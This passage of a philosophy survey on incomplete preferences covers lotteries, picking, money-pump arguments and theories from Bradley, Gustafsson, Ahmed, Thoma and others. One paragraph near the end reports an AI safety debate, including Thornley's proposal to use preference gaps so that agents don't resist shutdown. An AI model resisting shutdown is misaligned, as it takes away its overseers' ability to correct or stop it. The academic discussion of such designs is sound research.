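| Lottery 1, second person | Banker | Artist |
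| Lottery 2, first person | Artist and $1,000 | Banker |
| Lottery 2, second person | Artist and $1,000 | Banker |

Lottery 1 is certain to produce one artist and one banker. Lottery 2 will produce either two artists with a little extra money or two bankers. If the lives are incomparable, turning one banker into an artist, or the reverse, should make the outcome neither better nor worse, and the extra money shouldn't change that. So neither possible outcome of Lottery 2 is better than either possible outcome of Lottery 1. Negative Dominance, here a principle about which lottery is better, then implies that Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1.

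But each person has an even chance of either life in both lotteries, and Lottery 2 adds $1,000 to the artist's life, so each person has better chances in Lottery 2. Tarsney and colleagues assume a principle called Personal Good, which applies when everyone is equally likely to exist in either lottery. Under this principle, a lottery is better overall if it gives some people better chances, in the sense of Stochastic Dominance, and gives everyone else chances that are at least as good. Lottery 2 is then better after all, and this contradiction suggests that the two lives were comparable.

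Counting an incomparable change as no loss is the mistake behind Strong Competitiveness, and it makes "better than" cyclic. The same problem affects the possible objection that two artists with extra money are better than one artist and one banker because one person is better off and nobody is worse off. If they were better, Negative Dominance would not rule anything out here.

The argument also applies beyond careers. If we replace the banker's life with never existing, it counts against the view that adding a person makes an outcome incomparable with the original. If we replace the two people with two groups, it counts against many views on which there is no precise rate of exchange between values such as total welfare and equality. These are conclusions about value, so someone could accept them and still have no preference between skiing and the beach. Lederman defends a link in the other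 direction, from incomplete value to incomplete preferences. If neither of two things is better and they aren't equally good, Mira can fairly ask what reason she has to form a preference between them, so rationality probably requires complete preferences only if value is complete. The argument about lives would remove that obstacle, but it wouldn't show that rationality requires complete preferences.

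Some critics object to Personal Good for reasons unrelated to gaps. Suppose one lottery leaves two people both at a welfare level of 1 or both at 0, depending on a coin toss. Another uses the toss to decide which of them ends up slightly above 1 and which at 0. Personal Good implies that the second lottery is better, because each person's chances are slightly better, but an egalitarian may prefer the first, which guarantees equality. One might also doubt that better chances are good for anyone, because nobody benefits from how her life might have gone.

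A stranger example shows that Personal Good and Negative Dominance can't both hold without exception, even if all outcomes are comparable. Suppose a lottery has infinitely many possible worlds as outcomes. In the first world, one person has a bad life. In the second, that person has a good life and two new people have bad ones. In the third, those three have good lives and four new people have bad ones, and so on. The first world has a probability of one third, and each later world is two thirds as likely as the one before it. Bad lives outnumber good ones by one in every world, yet each possible person, if she exists, has a two-thirds chance of a good life. A second lottery swaps the good lives and the bad ones. Good lives are then certain to outnumber bad ones, but each possible person, if she exists, has only a one-third chance of a good life. Personal Good implies that the first lottery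 is better, although on most views of value it is certain to turn out worse. Since at least one principle must have exceptions, it is less surprising that one might also fail when there are only two people and a coin.

### What to give up

The coauthors draw three different conclusions from their result. Spears takes it as an argument against incomparability, Lederman rejects Negative Dominance, and Tarsney rejects Personal Good. Someone thinking about preferences can respond in much the same ways, by denying that gaps are rational, denying that preferences between gambles must rest on overall preferences between their outcomes, or giving up a standard axiom.

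Denying gaps would resolve all the cases at once, and Gustafsson and Dorr and colleagues have independent arguments for doing so. But we would then have to say that one should either prefer one of the flood and the avalanche to the other or treat them as exactly tied. It also seems backwards to settle how two lives compare by studying lotteries over them. Lederman makes a comparison with money. People may disagree about how much various casino bets are worth, or doubt that there is an answer, without becoming any less sure which pile of dollar bills contains more money. On this view, the puzzles may show only that gambles are hard to rank. Lederman still counts them as some evidence against gaps, since without gaps there would be no conflict in Mira's case.

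Rejecting Negative Dominance also resolves both Mira's puzzle and the argument about lives, because both rely on it. Francis and Gustafsson reject it, and so, in effect, does anyone who represents preferences with a set of utility functions while valuing each good linearly. All of them must accept that you may take either lopsided package but may not toss a coin between them when the plain one is available.

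Keeping both gaps and Negative Dominance is harder, because giving up any one other axiom leaves a puzzle unsolved. Giving up Independence allows Mira to refuse the Hard Game but doesn't solve the puzzle of the two lotteries over lives, where the argument never uses Independence. Giving up Personal Good, as Tarsney does, doesn't solve Mira's puzzle. Schoenfield and Bales and colleagues are committed to keeping both gaps and Negative Dominance, since the Never Worse Principle implies Negative Dominance. They must therefore reject Independence for a person who is neutral about risk. If they extend their view to the value of outcomes, they must also deny that a lottery is better when it gives everyone better chances.

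## Choosing when preferences are silent, once and repeatedly

The principles that let the woman take the plain box cause problems with gambles. Gaps in her preferences can also cause problems when she knows exactly what she is getting, if she chooses more than once. A single choice is mostly safe. If she looks into both boxes and sees skiing and a dollar (A+) in one and the beach (B) in the other, hardly anyone who believes in gaps thinks she must take A+. But suppose she takes the beach voucher, and the travel agent then offers to exchange it for a ski voucher without a dollar (A). She has no preference between those two either, so it seems that she may accept. She then has A when she could have had A+, although she never turned down anything she preferred to what she took.

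### Options that nothing beats

Amartya Sen distinguished optimal options from maximal ones. An option is *optimal* for someone if she finds it at least as preferable as every other option open to her, and *maximal* if she prefers no other open option to it. When the woman can have A+, A or B, none of the three is optimal, because she finds neither A+ nor B at least as preferable as the other. But A+ and B are maximal. If the beach with a dollar (B+) is also available, only A+ and B+ are maximal.

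Bradley explains in *Pick the sugar* that, for someone with transitive preferences, every optimal option is maximal, and if any option is optimal, all the maximal ones are. Optimal and maximal options therefore differ only when her preferences have gaps. Any finite set of options contains at least one maximal option, so she still has something to choose despite the gaps, provided that being maximal is good enough. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) similarly find in *Small amendment arguments* that arguments from small improvements need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

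Bradley calls the proviso "maximality is sufficient for permission". It is the Never Worse Principle applied to a choice with only one state. A good objection to it would therefore also be a good objection to the Never Worse Principle, without involving any gambles.

### Picking

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser introduced the usual term, *picking*, for selecting an option when preferences don't settle which one to take. Their 1977 article distinguishes picking, which is selecting one thing over another without a reason, from *choosing*, which is selecting it for a reason. Buridan's ass, stuck between two identical bales of hay, can't choose between them but can pick one to avoid starving. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of candies that look identical to you, where you may take only one and would rather have one than none.

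You can justify taking *a* candy, but you have no reason to take that one rather than the one beside it, and nobody would ask you for one. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. Stone also distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch and from tossing a coin.

When the woman takes the beach voucher from an open box, she resembles someone picking a candy, because she has no preference for what she takes. But she has plenty of reasons on both sides, and they don't settle the matter, so she has to pick. If someone taped a dollar to one of the candies, you would stop picking and choose that one, whereas the woman may go on picking after someone adds a dollar to the ski voucher.

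This difference matters when she picks more than once. You could swap one candy for another all afternoon and never end up with a worse one, because indifference is transitive. A lack of preference that comes from gaps isn't transitive, so a series of picks can leave the woman worse off even if no single pick does.

### Eligible options and commitments

Joseph Raz thought that reasons normally make several options *eligible*. He opposed the view that a person's reasons always require one option unless they happen to balance exactly. The value of a legal career makes law sensible to pursue, and the value of a musical career makes music sensible too. Someone who goes into law needn't believe that her reasons favoured it over music. Her reasons made both careers eligible, and her will determined which one she chose.

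Ruth Chang gives the will a larger role. In her view, as Bradley reports it, a person can create a reason by committing herself to one option. Chang calls such reasons "voluntarist" or "willed", in contrast to "given" reasons, which don't depend on an act of will. A willed reason can exist only when the given reasons have "run out" and don't determine what the person has most reason to do. So the woman can't will herself a reason to take A when she could have A+, because her given reasons settle that choice. But she can commit herself to skiing and so gain a reason to take A+ rather than B.

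The restriction answers the worry that anybody could justify anything by willing hard enough. But it doesn't prevent the downhill trades. If she commits herself to the beach in the morning and to skiing in the afternoon, she has a reason for each swap. Her willed reasons prevent such trades only if she sticks to them.

Such a commitment also wouldn't give her a reason to leave the dollar in the original case. If she commits to skiing before she takes one of the two closed boxes, each box is still equally likely to hold the ski voucher, and only one has a dollar in it.

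### A losing series of trades

Martin Peterson turned the downhill trades into an objection to prospectism, the rule on which an option is permitted if it comes out best on some coherent completion of her preferences. A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves someone poorer with nothing to show for it. Suppose that the woman has the ski voucher and a dollar, and that the agent makes her three offers:

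| | She has | She can swap it for | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | Skiing and a dollar | The beach | None |
| Offer 2 | The beach | Skiing | None |
| Offer 3 | Skiing | Skiing and a dollar, for a fee of 50 cents | She prefers to swap |

If she accepts all three, she is back where she started but has paid 50 cents. Bales and colleagues describe a similar cycle, though they set the problem aside. In their version, she pays ten cents each time she improves the beach holiday, so a hundred rounds would cost her $10.

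By the time she considers the second offer, A+ is no longer available. If what she may do depends only on her preferences between the outcomes still open to her, she may accept, because she has no preference between B and A. The series goes against her preference for A+ over A, but she never faces a choice between those two at any one moment.

The two boxes also never gave her a choice between A+ and A, but there she couldn't see which box held which voucher. Here she controls every step, and if she knows what the agent will offer, she can compare whole plans. Refusing every offer ends in A+, and accepting the first two ends in A. Even the modest claim that known preferences bind choice rules out the plan that ends in A. But if we apply the claim to each of the plan's two acts separately, it rules out neither.

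### A loss that she may avoid

Someone who thinks that only the woman's present preferences count can reply that she is free to stop, since none of her preferences requires either swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson agrees that such a scheme is a poor way to make money. The agent may trade the beach voucher for the ski voucher and a dollar, and the woman may then go home with the beach voucher. Someone with circular preferences, by contrast, wants to make each trade.

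The reply works less well as an answer to Peterson, who asked how rationality could *permit* a series of acts that one knows will lead to a sure loss. A defender could say that rationality permits each act but not the series. That is possible, but it raises the question of when the agent was irrational. The defender could instead deny that the series is irrational. According to Bradley, Brian Hedden seems to favour this answer in a related puzzle, and Doody gives it too. Hedden holds that all requirements of rationality concern a person at one time. If so, a series of permissible choices can't be criticised as irrational.

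Prospectism, Hare's preferred rule, doesn't avoid the problem. It allows the first swap because some completion puts B above A+, and it allows the second because another puts A above B. No single completion allows both, since it would have to rank B above A+, A+ above A, and A above B. So she can lose only by switching completions between offers. Critics of deferentialism complain that it lets her use one completion if the coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. Supporters of prospectism need to explain why it is any better to let her use one in the morning and another in the afternoon, even though her preferences haven't changed.

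Kaivanto's ensemble prospectism removes the freedom to switch by letting all the completions vote. Leaving ties aside, there are three ways to rank A+, A and B while keeping A+ above A. In the version Kaivanto works through, each ranking gives two points to its top outcome, one to the next and none to the last:

| Ranking | A+ | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+, B, A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A+, A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
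| A+, A, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The totals produce one complete ranking, with A+ first. The woman must therefore refuse the agent's first offer, and the pump never starts.

Kaivanto adds that she is more likely than not to get the more valuable option this way, and compares her position to a number game. Two slips of paper have different numbers on them, and you turn one over at random and guess whether its number is the larger. You can beat even odds by choosing a threshold at random and guessing "larger" only if the number is above it. If the threshold falls between the two numbers, you are sure to be right, and otherwise your chance is one half. For the woman, A is the threshold. If B ranks below A, then A+ is certainly better than B, and if B ranks above A, Kaivanto treats A+ and B as equally likely to be better.

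The comparison suits someone who has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is, since there is then a fact for her to guess. For someone with a real gap, there is no such fact, so the vote gives her a new ranking instead of revealing one she already has. That ranking depends on which outcomes she lists. The beach beat plain skiing when the list included A+, the sweetened ski holiday. If she replaces A+ with B+, a sweetened beach holiday, the same count puts B+ first, A second and B last, so the beach now loses to plain skiing even though neither holiday has changed. Ensemble prospectism also requires her to take the dollar when the boxes are open and hold A+ and B, though a gap was supposed to leave that choice free.

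### The holiday puzzle

Hedden's puzzle, which Bradley discusses, makes the loss harder to excuse because no trader is involved. Suppose the woman sees a ski voucher in one box and a beach voucher in another on Monday, and has to put $50 into one of them. (Bradley's version uses scuba diving and a safari.) On Tuesday, she may take either box. She has no preference between the holidays, even with $50 added to one of them.

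Suppose she puts the money with the ski voucher. On Tuesday, she can have either skiing and $50 or just the beach, and she prefers neither to the other. But if she takes the beach voucher, she misses out on $50 that she could have put with it on Monday. Her four possible plans lead to skiing or the beach, each with or without the money. On Monday, she would reject the two that leave her without the money.

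Bradley draws three claims out of the case, each of them attractive, which can't all be true:

- A person's preferences can have gaps.
- If she prefers no available option to a given one, she may take it.
- She may not take the box without the money on Tuesday.

Hare's argument about prospects doesn't show which of these claims is right, because nothing is hidden on Tuesday, so prospectism permits taking either box. The holiday puzzle is therefore a problem for both sides of the dispute about the dollar.

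Bradley gives up the second claim. One way to do so is to let plans constrain later choices. When the woman puts the money with the ski voucher, she also plans to take that box, and on Tuesday she must carry out the plan. Adam Elga objects that the requirements on the same decision would then depend on its history. If she had come across the boxes on Tuesday, with the $50 already in place, she could have taken either one. It is odd that she loses this freedom because she put the money there herself, since the contents of each box are the same in both cases.

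If she would spend her week on the beach annoyed about the $50, the outcomes on Tuesday differ from those in the example, and she may well prefer to go skiing. But Bradley thinks that if past choices are irrelevant to what she should do now, she has no justification for treating a holiday differently just because of what she did on Monday.

Another objection is that a plan could require someone to act against her preferences, which, in a line Bradley quotes, would "seem to defy the very notion of preference". This is a serious problem for a person with circular preferences who relies on a plan to stop cycling through the same options. It has little force against the woman's plan, which never requires her to reject an option she prefers, because it has to guide her only where her preferences don't settle the choice.

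Peterson raised the further difficulty that the chooser might not have known on Monday that she would have a choice on Tuesday, and so might not have made a plan. This doesn't much trouble Bradley, because it isn't clear that we should demand coherence from someone who doesn't know what she will be offered.

Robert Williams and Sarah Moss have proposed theories on which she makes up her mind as she chooses. If she puts the money with the ski voucher, she comes to identify with the completions on which doing so was best, and on all of those she prefers skiing and $50 to the beach. This gives the right result on Tuesday. Bradley objects that it requires too large a change of attitude. Putting some banknotes in a box does not obviously make her prefer skiing. These theories also rule out any compromise that is second best on every completion, such as a dessert that is moderately healthy and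 moderately tasty, though Bradley thinks a rational person might want one.

### Rational picking

Bradley's own solution has two layers. The lower layer is the woman's preferences, which determine most of what she may do. She may take any optimal option, and she may not take one that isn't maximal. Her preferences don't settle whether she may take an option that is maximal but not optimal. She then has to pick, and Bradley thinks some ways of picking are more rational than others when there is a gap in her preferences, whereas any way of picking between identical candies will do.

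Bradley recommends picking in a way that coheres with one's earlier choices. On Monday, the woman takes on a commitment to pick the box with the money. She needn't think about this, let alone make a vow, which distinguishes Bradley's commitments from plans and from Chang's commitments. Bradley compares it to asserting a claim, which commits the speaker to whatever follows from it, whether or not she has worked out what that is.

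She can always keep such a commitment without acting against a preference. If we leave out ties, and assume that the money is worth the same to her with either holiday, her coherent completions come in four kinds. The table shows what each would have her do, given that the $50 in fact went in with the ski voucher (A+ and B+ now include $50):

| Ranking, best first | Where the money should go on Monday | What to take on Tuesday |
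|---|---|---|
| A+, B+, A, B | With skiing | A+ |
| A+, A, B+, B | With skiing | A+ |
| B+, A+, B, A | With the beach | A+ |
| B+, B, A+, A | With the beach | B |

On Monday all four completions rank B+ above B, so on each of them she shouldn't put the money with the ski voucher and then take B. On Tuesday B is the best option left on the last completion, because on that completion the money went into the wrong box. But the completions on which Monday's choice was best still rank A+ highest among the remaining options. In general, if a series of choices is best on some completion, each choice in it is best on that completion when its turn comes. So she can follow the series through, using her earlier choice only to break the deadlock.

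Bradley's argument for picking this way is that, as long as her preferences stay the same, she will never end up with something when she could have had something she preferred. That is a good reason to adopt the policy, but it is less clear that it makes a single lapse irrational. On Tuesday, she doesn't prefer A+ to B, so keeping to the policy doesn't get her anything she prefers. Bradley compares the policy to regular exercise, which is worth doing even though no particular Tuesday's exercise matters much. He also leaves open whether the favoured option is obligatory or merely recommended, and whether she may sometimes break the policy. If the option is only recommended, she *may* take the box without the money, and Bradley is closer to Hedden than he first appears.

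If the requirement is strict, it makes what she may do depend on more than her preferences between the outcomes in front of her. It also conflicts with the Never Worse Principle, which permits either box on Tuesday. Bales and colleagues suggest that plans, or attention to past decisions, might protect people with gaps in their preferences from money pumps. To accept such protection, Bales and colleagues would have to restrict their principle to choices on which earlier choices have no bearing.

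None of this implies that the woman should take the dollar in Hare's case, where a coin toss decided which voucher went with the dollar and she has no earlier choice to stay coherent with. But Bradley's theory allows other rational ways of picking, and someone could propose that taking free money is one of them.

### Paying to avoid a choice

Gustafsson draws the opposite lesson, that rational people don't have gaps. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he looks for a pump that a person with gaps is *required* to go along with. He doesn't think the simple trades from A+ to B to A will do, since someone who sees them coming can refuse the first one. In fact, Gustafsson argues that she must refuse it, for these reasons:

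1. Making both swaps is irrational, because she knowingly gives up a dollar that she could have kept for free.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and her beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second swap is not irrational. She prefers neither of the things then open to her, and A+ is a sunk cost.
4. So if she makes both swaps, the first is irrational.
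5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will in fact do later. So the first swap is irrational even if she would have stopped there.

In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) held the milder view that the first swap is irrational only if she goes on to make the second. He later gave up this view because it lets a later act change whether an earlier one was rational.

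The conclusion is a rule of precaution. If she can have something now, she must not exchange it for a choice between a slightly worse version of it and something that she doesn't prefer to that worse version. The rule saves her from the simple trades. It can't help with the holiday puzzle, where both of Monday's options lead to a choice in which she might leave the money behind. And Gustafsson shows that it makes her lose money elsewhere. Say she has a ski voucher and $2, and she knows that the agent will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

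| | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | Skiing and $1 | She gets offer 2 |
| Offer 2 | Skiing | She gets offer 3 |
| Offer 3 | Beach and $1 | She gets offer 4 |
| Offer 4 | Beach | She keeps skiing and $2 |

She has a gap in her preferences between the holidays, and adding a couple of dollars to either one doesn't close it. She works backwards from the last offer, where she could rationally take the beach or keep what she has. If she refuses offer 3, then, she might end up with the beach and no money, which is worse than the beach with $1, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the beach with $1. Precaution therefore requires her to accept offer 3. This means that at offer 2 she is choosing between skiing with no money and the beach with $1, and she might choose either. So if she refuses offer 1, she might end up skiing with no money, and she can't end up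 with anything she prefers to skiing with $1, which is what offer 1 would give her. Precaution therefore requires her to accept offer 1, and she goes skiing with $1 when she could have refused every offer and gone skiing with $2.

This avoids the reply that she may stop, because she must now make the losing trade to follow her own precaution. Gustafsson adds that rational preferences should not force anyone to be irrational in any possible situation, however unlikely, and concludes that she should not have gaps.

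But it is strange that she should have to pay a dollar here. She can refuse all four times, and no refusal goes against her preferences, so she is paying to protect herself from choices she could simply decline to make. She may be certain she would decline them, because she always sticks with what she has when she can't decide. Gustafsson replies that his argument for precaution assumes nothing about what she expects to do, so her certainty makes none of its premises less plausible. That is true, but if the premises require her to pay for protection against something she is certain she won't do, that is a reason to doubt one of them.

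On Bradley's theory, the mistake would be the third premise, that earlier options are irrelevant. If the woman reaches the last offer, she has already turned down the beach and $1. Taking the beach without the dollar would not cohere with that choice, so she should keep skiing and $2. Refusing offer 3 is then no longer risky, and she no longer has the reasons for accepting offers 1 and 2.

Wlodek Rabinowicz doubts the second premise instead. Each swap in the simple trades is acceptable on one of the rankings the agent is undecided between, but making both swaps is unacceptable on all of them. So the series could be irrational even if neither swap is. Gustafsson answers that a prohibition on the series is useless if it never rules out a particular step, since people can act only at particular times.

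Someone who thinks that only preferences between present outcomes matter can't easily use Bradley's solution, because they agree with Gustafsson that what the woman turned down earlier is irrelevant. They must side with Rabinowicz, accept that the losing series of choices was rational, or deny that rational preferences can have gaps. If they accept the series, they must reject Gustafsson's opening premise that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free.

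Gustafsson also answers the complaint that no finite mind could rank everything. He suggests that a preference is a disposition to arrive at a ranking if one were to compare two things. A pocket calculator can work out the sum of any pair of numbers without storing every sum, and a person with complete preferences likewise need not store infinitely many rankings. But this doesn't give the woman with the vouchers a preference, because she has made the comparison and found no ranking.

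AI safety researchers have debated whether agents with gaps in their preferences would in practice come to fill them, which is a separate question from whether rationality requires complete preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that a system with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts or commitments that complete them. Their example is two people who must agree on a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with mushroom. If each vetoes any trade he dislikes, they may get stuck with mushroom when a trade through anchovy would have led to pepperoni, and they could do better by agreeing in advance to accept some of those trades. Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use gaps to design agents that don't resist being shut down, replies that an agent can avoid getting stuck in this way and keep its gaps if it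 refuses any series of trades when another available series leads to something it prefers, and picks freely among the rest. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley also stresses that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. Wentworth objects that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers that an agent can attach probabilities to future offers, and that an offer it never foresaw gives it no reason to change its preferences beforehand. But Thornley concedes that an agent may have no reason to preserve a gap either, since filling it wouldn't lead to any choice the agent now disprefers.

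## Are preferences the standard, or the reasons and desires behind them?

A woman who swaps skiing and a dollar (A+) for the beach (B), and then the beach for skiing alone (A), has plainly done badly. One explanation is that she prefers A+ to A and has ended up with A. Another is that she wants money and has given up a dollar for nothing. These explanations agree here because the dollar is her only reason for preferring A+. They no longer agree in the two-box case, where she has no preference between the contents of the sweetened box and those of the plain one, however the coin landed, but still wants the dollar. So it matters whether rational choice has to serve her preferences between outcomes or the desires behind them.

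### Preferences that already include every reason

Economists usually explain a person's choice by their constraints, beliefs and preferences. Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, argues that preferences can explain choices this way only if they are "total" comparative evaluations, which rank alternatives by everything the person considers relevant. In everyday talk, we use the word more loosely. If Bonnie stays home because she promised to babysit, we might say that she preferred to go out with her friends but kept her promise. An economist would say that she preferred to stay home because she had promised. On this account, her promise helped form her preference and doesn't compete with it.

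If preferences are the standard for rational choice, a reason can affect someone's choice only by changing what she believes or prefers. Suppose she prefers the beach to skiing, all things considered. The snow is still a reason to ski, but she already took it into account in forming that preference. Counting it again when she chose would give it more weight than she thinks it deserves.

A defender of the plain box can say the same about the dollar. The woman considers it when she compares A+ with B and again when she compares B+ with A, and it doesn't give her a preference either time. Counting it a third time, when she compares the boxes, seems to favour it unfairly.

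The reply is less convincing here than it is for someone who prefers the beach, because a preference reflects how her reasons balance, while the lack of one doesn't. Hausman sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank some alternatives, but he treats this as a limit of the theory, since people who can't compare alternatives "cannot choose on the basis of reasons". That fairly describes the woman when the two boxes are open. When they are closed, she is comparing two gambles, and Hare's side thinks she can compare those.

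### Going wrong by one's own lights

*What rationality is* (Ahmed 2020, also circulated as *Rational choice*) starts from the old idea that it is irrational to choose means that frustrate one's own ends. Ahmed adds that a theory of rationality should give irrational people a reason to change that they themselves could appreciate. If we couldn't persuade someone to change by pointing to her own choices, she isn't irrational in this sense, however strange those choices seem.

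The definition concerns whole sequences of decisions. List every final outcome that a sequence could lead to, and ask which of them you would accept in a straight choice from the list. You are rational if, in every possible sequence, your choices along the way lead only to outcomes that you would have accepted. In symbols, for every sequence T,

C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*),

where T\* is the set of possible outcomes, C(T\*) is the set you would accept from it, and C\*(T) is the set that your step-by-step choices might bring about.

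Suppose that when you choose between two amounts of wine, you always take the larger, but when you can have none, one or two glasses, you want exactly one. At a party, the host offers you a glass and will offer a second if you accept. If you take the first, you will take the second. So you will end up with no wine or two glasses, and only your own choices keep you from having one. You can see the problem yourself, and you would have good reason to agree if the host offered to limit you to one glass.

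This standard is undemanding enough to allow some people to prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. It also doesn't require reasons for choices. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and called him irrational because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. Ahmed answers that lacking a reason to keep a pattern of choice is different from having a reason to change it. Nobody can give a reason for preferring avocado to broccoli, either. So on Ahmed's view, being unable to explain why she took the plain box wouldn't count against the woman. Taking it once doesn't frustrate any of her ends.

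She also does better with Gustafsson's four offers if she follows Ahmed's view, whereas working backwards led her to give up a dollar she could have kept. Ahmed would have her consider every outcome that is still possible. She refuses the first two offers, of skiing with less money, because she can still end up with skiing and $2. She accepts the third, the beach and $1, because refusing could leave her at the beach with nothing. She prefers none of the other outcomes to this one.

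Ahmed doesn't discuss the two boxes, but the definition has an awkward consequence for people who think she must take the dollar. Suppose she will look inside before she chooses, and is ready to take either box whatever she sees. She might then take the beach on heads and skiing without the dollar on tails, which is what the plain box would give her. When Ahmed extends the definition to uncertainty, the outcomes of a sequence are gambles like this one. So her dispositions are irrational taken together if she would have rejected this gamble beforehand from among all those she could end up with. To avoid this, she can become willing to take the plain box unseen, or she can stop picking freely once she has looked. She could do the second by picking as if a single complete ranking guided her however the coin landed, for instance by always going skiing. Ahmed's definition gives no reason to prefer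 either remedy. But it rules out the view, which many people find natural, that she must take the dollar when the boxes are closed but may take either box when they are open.

Ahmed uses a similar argument to derive a version of the Sure-Thing Principle. Suppose two gambles pay the same if it stays dry, but if it rains one pays X and the other Y. A second pair differs only in the payment that both gambles make if it stays dry. Someone prefers the gamble with X in the first pair and the gamble with Y in the second. If she instead chooses between X and Y after it has started to rain, she faces the same choice in both cases, so whichever she takes, in one of them she will end up with a gamble she would have rejected. Ahmed finds it odd that rationality should require this principle and not Transitivity. Defenders of the plain box can welcome this result, since their most natural answer to Francis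 and Gustafsson's proof is to reject Transitivity and keep the Sure-Thing Principle.

### How reasons produce preferences

Ahmed takes a person's ends as given. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, ask where those ends come from. They complain that standard theory allows people's beliefs to change but treats their most basic preferences as fixed.

In their theory, a motivating reason is a proposition that may affect someone's preference for the alternatives of which it is true. For a person who craves coffee, one such reason is that the café serves it. Each person also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of reasons. If M is the set of reasons that motivate her, she finds x at least as preferable as y exactly when

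{reasons in M true of x} ≥ {reasons in M true of y},

where ≥ is her weighing relation.

In one of their examples, a person wants health care to be available to everyone and to be cheap for her. The first desire has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1. She compares a universal plan that is expensive for her with a cheap plan that leaves some people out.

| What motivates her | Universal, expensive plan | Cheap, restricted plan | She prefers |
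|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cost to her | 0 | 1 | The restricted plan |
| Both considerations | 2 | 1 | The universal plan |

Between the first row and the second, she has learned nothing new about the plans and hasn't changed her weights. A property that didn't motivate her before now does, and her preference has reversed. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) call properties that motivate a person "motivationally salient".

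Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation can generate all of a person's preferences, across changes in what motivates her, if and only if she meets two conditions. She must be indifferent between two alternatives when the same motivating reasons are true of both. And when a new reason starts to motivate her, her preference between two alternatives must stay the same if that reason is true of neither. For example, if she starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, this shouldn't affect how she ranks two dinners without wine. The weights needn't simply add up, as they do in the table. How much a suit matters may depend on whether casual clothes come with it.

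Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, points out that a set of properties can fit someone's preferences without containing her reasons. If she prefers coffee to tea, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one, we could predict her choice from the colour of the cup, even though she doesn't care about colour. So we have to know which properties are her reasons before the theory can explain her preference.

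Dietrich and List assume that preferences are complete, but one could relax this by letting the weighing relation leave some combinations unranked. The woman with the vouchers might not rank snow plus a dollar against sun. Her reasons would then explain this gap just as they explain her preferences.

Dietrich and List also extend the theory to gambles. The ranking of a gamble depends on how likely it makes each combination of motivating reasons, so the sweetened box ranks higher whatever weights the woman gives to snow and sun. But this gives Hare's side no independent support, because Dietrich and List assume that people rank gambles by expected utility.

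### Thoma on preferences and desires

Dietrich and List think that what lies behind a preference explains it. Johanna Thoma thinks that we should also judge the preference by what lies behind it. In *Advice for the Steady* (2017), she argues that decision theorists commonly assume, usually without saying so, that a person's preferences over the objects of choice are the standard for judging her actions. Thoma calls this assumption preference-based instrumental rationality, and would replace it with a standard based on desires for simpler things, such as money or freedom from pain.

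Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) illustrates the difference with the example of a coffee break. At the start of her break, someone prefers watching one episode of a television show to watching none, and prefers none to two, because after two she won't finish her work. Once she has seen the first, she prefers to watch another, though she will later wish she had stopped. If she always acts on her current preferences and knows that she will, she watches nothing, although at every moment she prefers one episode to none.

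It seems she would do better to watch one episode and stop. But if her preferences are the standard, the standard changes when they do, and after the first episode it favours a second. If her desires are the standard, she may be able to rationally ignore her new preference. She may want a pleasant break and a finished day's work just as much as before, in which case the new preference misrepresents how much she cares about each. If her desires have changed as well, the puzzle remains.

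Thoma gives further reasons for this view in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* (2024). When a choice is hard, people consider the reasons for and against each option and form a preference only near the end, so they can make mistakes along the way. Someone might come to prefer an option that she considers worse in one respect and better in none. If preferences were the only standard, she would be rationally required to choose it, which is hard to believe. Thoma also mentions economists who try to correct people's choices to serve those people's own goals. These economists must think that the goals are different from the preferences they are correcting. Thoma rightly considers this last argument weak, since the economists could be wrong. The argument from mistakes is much better.

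If Thoma is right, the usual axioms don't bind everyone. The money-pump argument against circular preferences relies on your desire for money to explain what is wrong with paying to get back to where you started. But it also assumes that you will act on your preferences at every step, and if your preferences aren't the standard, you don't have to. You could turn down a trade that you prefer to make, or change your preferences for a while. Thoma concludes that well-ordered preferences, the Sure-Thing Principle and the rule that one should always choose what one most prefers bind only people who want their dispositions to choose to stay stable over time and across contexts. This is why the advice is "for the steady". A woman who doesn't mind leaning towards the beach today and the mountains tomorrow would have no general duty to fill the gap in her preferences.

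Thoma's standard only partly supports the view that she must take the dollar. Francis and Gustafsson's argument about considerations, which weighs snow, sun and money separately, fits the standard well. But their proof that she must be indifferent about which holiday comes with heads uses Transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle, so on Thoma's view it works only for steady agents. The argument about considerations also assumes that an even chance of snow serves her desire for snow equally well whichever way the coin has to land, and desires alone don't establish that.

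### Andreou's good, poor and great outcomes

Chrisoula Andreou's *Choosing Well* (2023), as Thoma describes it, keeps preferences as a standard and adds another. Besides comparing options, people appraise them one at a time as poor, good or great. Andreou calls these appraisals categorial, and holds that a rational person doesn't end up with an option in a lower category than she could have reached.

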